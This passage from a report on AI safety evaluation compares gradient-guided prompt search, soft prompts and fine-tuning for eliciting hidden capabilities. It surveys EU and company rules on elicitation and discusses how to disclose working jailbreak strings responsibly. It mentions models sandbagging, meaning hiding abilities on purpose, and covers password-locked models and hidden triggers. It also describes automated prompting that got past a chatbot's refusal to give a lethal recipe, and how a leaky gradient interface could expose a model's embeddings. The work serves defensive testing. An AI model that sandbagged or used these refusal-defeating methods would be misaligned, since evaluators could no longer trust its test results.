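Like a hard prompt, a soft prompt doesn't change the model's weights, but an evaluator has to train it on examples, as in fine-tuning. The essay from Redwood Research counts it as a form of fine-tuning for a specific capability, and Che and colleagues classed their attack on the input vectors as tampering.

Soft prompts also fall between the two in size. Lester and colleagues' five-vector prompt has 20,480 parameters, which is within the range that recovered 95 percent of the gain from full fine-tuning in Donoway and colleagues' experiments. But a soft prompt cannot make every change that training the weights can.

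The table compares these methods with limited-parameter fine-tuning, which addresses propensity more than capability.

| | Hard-prompt search | Soft prompt | Fine-tuning | Limited-parameter fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Gradients for the input | Gradients for the input | The weights, or a service that trains the model | The weights |
| Data | A target text or another score | Examples with answers | One to several hundred demonstrations, or tasks with a reliable grader | A few hundred examples of each behavior, plus controls |
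| Cost | 256,000 candidate prompts in a full GCG run | One training run for each length tried | From one training step to millions of dollars | About 14 to 89 minutes per run on a small model, with many runs |
| What success shows | Some text brings out the behavior in the original model | The original weights can produce the behavior, though perhaps not from any text | A retrained model can do the task | The model learns the behavior more easily than the controls suggest it should |
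| Typical false positive | The prompt contains the answers or orders the behavior | The vectors store answers or build a new skill | The training teaches the skill | The behavior is easy to learn for another reason |
| Typical false negative | The search gets stuck or maximizes the wrong score | The prompt is too short or the training too brief | The demonstrations are poor, the model never earns a reward, or it resists training | The examples are too unlike the hidden behavior, or the fraction is wrong |

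## What do evaluators and rules ask for, and who can run the search?

Rules and company policies call for evaluators to work hard at bringing out what a model can do, but mostly leave the choice of method open. Gradient-guided prompt search requires white-box access, which outsiders seldom get to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

### What the EU's code expects

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes how developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models should manage severe risks. Signing is optional, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, and enforcement was due to start a year later.

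Developers that sign the Code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, and must minimize the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, such as sandbagging. The Code's examples of elicitation methods include extra test-time compute, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. At a minimum, evaluators must match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. They must also match the model's expected use, for example by giving it tools equivalent to those it will have in that use.

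The Code's definition of elicitation covers propensities as well as capabilities. Matching misusers' skill mainly helps with capabilities, since that skill limits how much they can get out of the model. Matching expected use is more relevant to propensities, which depend on the situations in which the model will be used.

It is debatable whether the Code requires gradient-guided search. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, beyond ordinary best practice, and an adapted GCG has recovered knowledge that ordinary prompts missed. If a developer releases the weights, people who want to misuse the model can run the search too. But fine-tuning has usually recovered more capability with less compute, so a developer who fine-tunes well could reasonably argue that a prompt search would add little. That argument fails for propensities, because fine-tuning can create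 the behavior being tested. However, gradient search has a poor record of finding hidden triggers, so it is hard to call it state of the art for testing propensities either.

The search fits better with the Code's rules on safeguards. Developers must test safeguards under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks, and GCG began as a way to defeat refusals.

### What evaluators and developers ask of themselves

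METR's 2024 guidelines and the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* advise evaluators. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describe each developer's own approach.

| Source | Standard for elicitation | Methods listed | Treatment of sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
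| METR | What plausible improvements after training could achieve | At least basic fine-tuning, plus the best available tools and scaffolding | Suggests testing the procedure on a password-locked model |
| AI Security Institute | The upper limit of the model's abilities | Better prompts, tools, scaffolds, choosing the best of several answers, several copies of the model working together | Not mentioned |
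| OpenAI | What the expected attacker could extract | The strongest settings, a version that hardly ever refuses, the best scaffolds, and fine-tuning if the weights will be public | Overcome it, or assume a conservative upper bound |
| Google | What systems people will probably build with the model | Scaffolding, inference compute and "other augmentations" | Tracks whether models could get around basic oversight |
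| Anthropic | No specific standard | None prescribed | Wants outside reviewers who know how evaluations can mislead |

METR asks evaluators to improve their setup on one set of tasks and then measure performance on another. A much better score on the first set suggests that they have fitted the setup to those tasks. When a model fails because it lacks a fact, METR counts the failure as spurious if adding the same text to every prompt would fix it. By that reasoning, an optimized prompt that helps on nearly all tasks has probably removed a spurious failure. If the prompt helps on only one kind of task, the failure may be what METR calls a tradeoff, which is easy to fix for particular tasks but may have no easy fix that works for all of them.

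METR suggests using a password-locked model, which would give evaluators some idea of how often their search finds a hidden capability when one exists. METR describes its guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them.

The AI Security Institute cites research suggesting that elicitation can improve a model as much as training it with five to twenty times more compute. It has its researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study and report failures as well as successes. Failed prompt searches would be especially worth recording, because later evaluators need them to estimate how often a search fails.

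OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets the EU Code and California's AI law, says that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had done so. Under that approach, a failed search gives the developer less reason to relax its safeguards.

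OpenAI's fallback for sandbagging is harder to apply. To set an upper bound on the score a model would get if it tried, evaluators have to estimate the ability it may be hiding. They could use the scores of similar models, but the suspect model might be better than those.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising the framework. The company was still using it on September 1, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity.

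Google acknowledges that others may put much more effort into elicitation than it puts into assessing risk, and concludes that its evaluations need to be conservative. To assess a model's ability to do AI research, it can also use evidence of how much its own work has sped up, since it does not expect anyone else to try much harder to elicit that ability. Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below the capability levels that worry it most, in case a model reaches one before its next assessment.

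Anthropic's first policy was more specific than later versions, with details such as spending 1 percent of compute on elicitation. In 2024, Anthropic replaced these details with a general requirement to match the efforts expected of adversaries, and in the July 2026 version elicitation appears only in the history of changes. Anthropic now commits to publishing its evidence about capabilities and behaviors, with outside review of some reports. The policy does not contain all of its commitments, because it has a separate compliance framework for California's law.

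METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts seven company policies that cover capability elicitation, compared with twelve that cover accountability. Anthropic is among the seven, so the count may reflect an earlier version of its policy.

### What testers report doing

Developers' reports on 2025 models describe fairly simple ways to get better results. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which covers eight developers, gives examples such as flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and five attempts per question in tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge.

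Automated prompting is already part of safeguard testing. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, describes AISI researchers asking a chatbot for the ingredients of a lethal mixture. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a recipe. An algorithm can do this using only the model's replies, so the method also works on closed models.

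Better elicitation is most likely to affect a decision when a model appears just below a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as "High" in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but not in AI self-improvement. A prompt that brought out some biological knowledge would probably change little, unless it suggested that a model had reached the next level. A prompt that revealed much greater skill at AI research could change the self-improvement classification.

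### Who can compute the gradients

Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computing power can run the search. Contestants in the Jane Street puzzle ran it on models with 671 billion weights. Users of a closed model can usually only send and receive text, perhaps with the probabilities of a few tokens, and cannot compute a gradient from that.

Under the Code of Practice, developers must give evaluation teams, including independent external ones, adequate access to the model. This includes, "as appropriate", access to gradients, activations and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, so a developer could refuse access to gradients if it thought text access was enough. The evaluators would then have to explain what they might miss without gradients.

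The Code also gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Developers may not store or analyze the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' permission. This restriction is useful for prompt search because a developer that saw the successful prompts could train the model to resist those exact strings before the evaluation ended.

A capability evaluator with access to a helpful-only model, one trained to comply with every request, can also focus the search on obstacles other than refusals, since the model seldom refuses. Redwood Research notes that developers can use the same helpful-only model to evaluate many capabilities. A propensity evaluator still needs to test the version that people will use.

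Some outside assessors now work inside a developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces assessments by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, with a secure on-site environment. Assessors in such an arrangement could use gradient-guided search if the developer let them run their own code on the weights.

### What the workarounds lose

The simplest workaround is for the developer to run the search, which needs no new outside access. But the public then has to trust a company that may benefit from finding nothing. The developer could choose a score that the search is likely to fail on, stop early or try too few starting prompts. Outside evaluators can reduce this problem by fixing the score, budget and control models in advance and checking the complete logs. They would still have to trust that the developer ran the search on the right model.

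With structured access, outsiders work on the developer's premises or send requests to a restricted interface. Both can protect the weights, but a careless interface could leak information about them. At each position in the prompt, GCG calculates its estimates for all tokens from the product Eg, where E is the table of token embeddings and g is the gradient. (Subtracting the current token's value does not affect the ranking.) Suppose each embedding has 4,096 numbers and each request returns the full list Eg for 20 positions. After about 205 requests, an outsider could have 4,096 linearly independent lists, enough to work out the length of the embeddings and the whole table, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

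GCG can work with much less access. The interface could return only the 256 best tokens at each position and the candidates' scores, or it could run the whole search and return the finished prompts. But with a fixed interface, evaluators couldn't design a new score when the first one failed. Łucki and colleagues recovered unlearned knowledge with a score that compared the internal activity of two models. A service that let evaluators specify only target texts could not have supported that score.

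Deeper access could also leak trade secrets, and the developer's staff would have to spend time helping evaluators. Developers can limit both problems by dividing duties among several people and appointing one contact for the evaluators.

An outsider without special access can optimize a prompt on an open model and then try it on a closed one. Zou and colleagues found that some jailbreaks transferred this way, though success varied widely between models. Transfer is plausible for refusals because many developers train their models to refuse in similar ways. It is much less promising for a password or a sandbagging habit that only the closed model has, since searching on the open model reveals nothing about it. A failed transfer is therefore very weak evidence that the closed model has no hidden behavior.

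The last option is to search without gradients, by having a language model propose prompts and keeping those that work best. This tests the closed model directly and often produces more natural text, but the search has little to guide it when the behavior is too rare to appear in samples, unless the developer provides token probabilities. It can also take a great many queries, which the developer may limit or block. Lacking gradients may matter little for an ordinary capability test, since optimizers that don't use them have produced the best-documented gains. It could matter more for a behavior that appears only after an unusual combination of words.

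### The cost of making it routine

One search can take little compute, but a convincing evaluation needs many. An evaluator who looks for ten behaviors from ten starting prompts each, on both the suspect model and a control, needs 200 runs. With Zou and colleagues' settings, those runs would test 51.2 million candidates in total. People would also have to check the results, test the prompts on new tasks and find out whether similar prompts occur when the model is in use.

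The evidence mostly supports critics who say that the same staff and computing would often draw out more capabilities through fine-tuning, better scaffolding or longer test runs, but it is less clear for propensities. METR's November 2025 document on safety frameworks under the EU Code includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviors alongside state-of-the-art elicitation. Prompt search could contribute to such testing if the evaluator had a suitable score to optimize, but so could methods that need less staff time and computing.

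### Publishing prompts that work

A successful search can also produce a string that is dangerous to publish. If a 20-token string makes a closed model give forbidden biological advice, anyone who reads the string can paste it in. Publishing does the most harm when the evaluator had privileged access to gradients, because attackers could not easily have found the string themselves. Attackers could run the search themselves on an open model, but a published string would save them the effort, and the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

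Keeping every prompt secret would prevent other researchers from checking whether a prompt contained the answers, told the model to produce the behavior, or worked equally well on a control model.

Staged disclosure is a compromise in which the evaluator first tells the developer, then lets a regulator or a few trusted researchers repeat the test, and publishes the prompt only once it is no longer dangerous. Parts of this process already exist. The Code of Practice lists secure release of elicitation techniques to the EU's AI Office as one way to show that results are reproducible, and OpenAI's rules for embedded assessments include responsible disclosure periods.

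A developer might block only the prompts it receives. An evaluator with 40 working prompts could check for this by disclosing 20 and withholding the rest to test the updated model. If the model resisted all 20 disclosed prompts but only three of the withheld ones, the developer would have blocked particular prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. A new search on the updated model would be a stronger test, because the withheld prompts might all be similar.

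Evaluators can also publish their results without the attack strings. A useful report would give the score they maximized, the number of runs and candidates, the success rate on new tasks and the results for the control model. It could add the prompt's length and perplexity. tairc's *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual* similarly recommends that test protocols begin with consequences instead of attack strings. As another precaution, the journalists at AISI withheld the chatbot's name.

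Anthropic has a related rule for its risk reports. It may remove information that people could exploit to cause harm, but it has to disclose that it removed something and aims to give a brief reason. When outside reviewers examine a report, they assess whether the removals were justified.

An evaluator could also publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt combined with a long random number. The hash would not reveal the prompt, but if the evaluator later released the prompt and the number, anyone could confirm that the prompt was the original one. Without the random number, someone could guess a short trigger by hashing every word in the vocabulary.

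A success rate without the prompt is less useful for propensities than for capabilities, because readers also need to know whether the prompt contained an instruction to behave that way. A description such as "an email implying that nobody checks the figures" might be enough without revealing the exact wording, if someone independent has read the prompt and confirmed the description.
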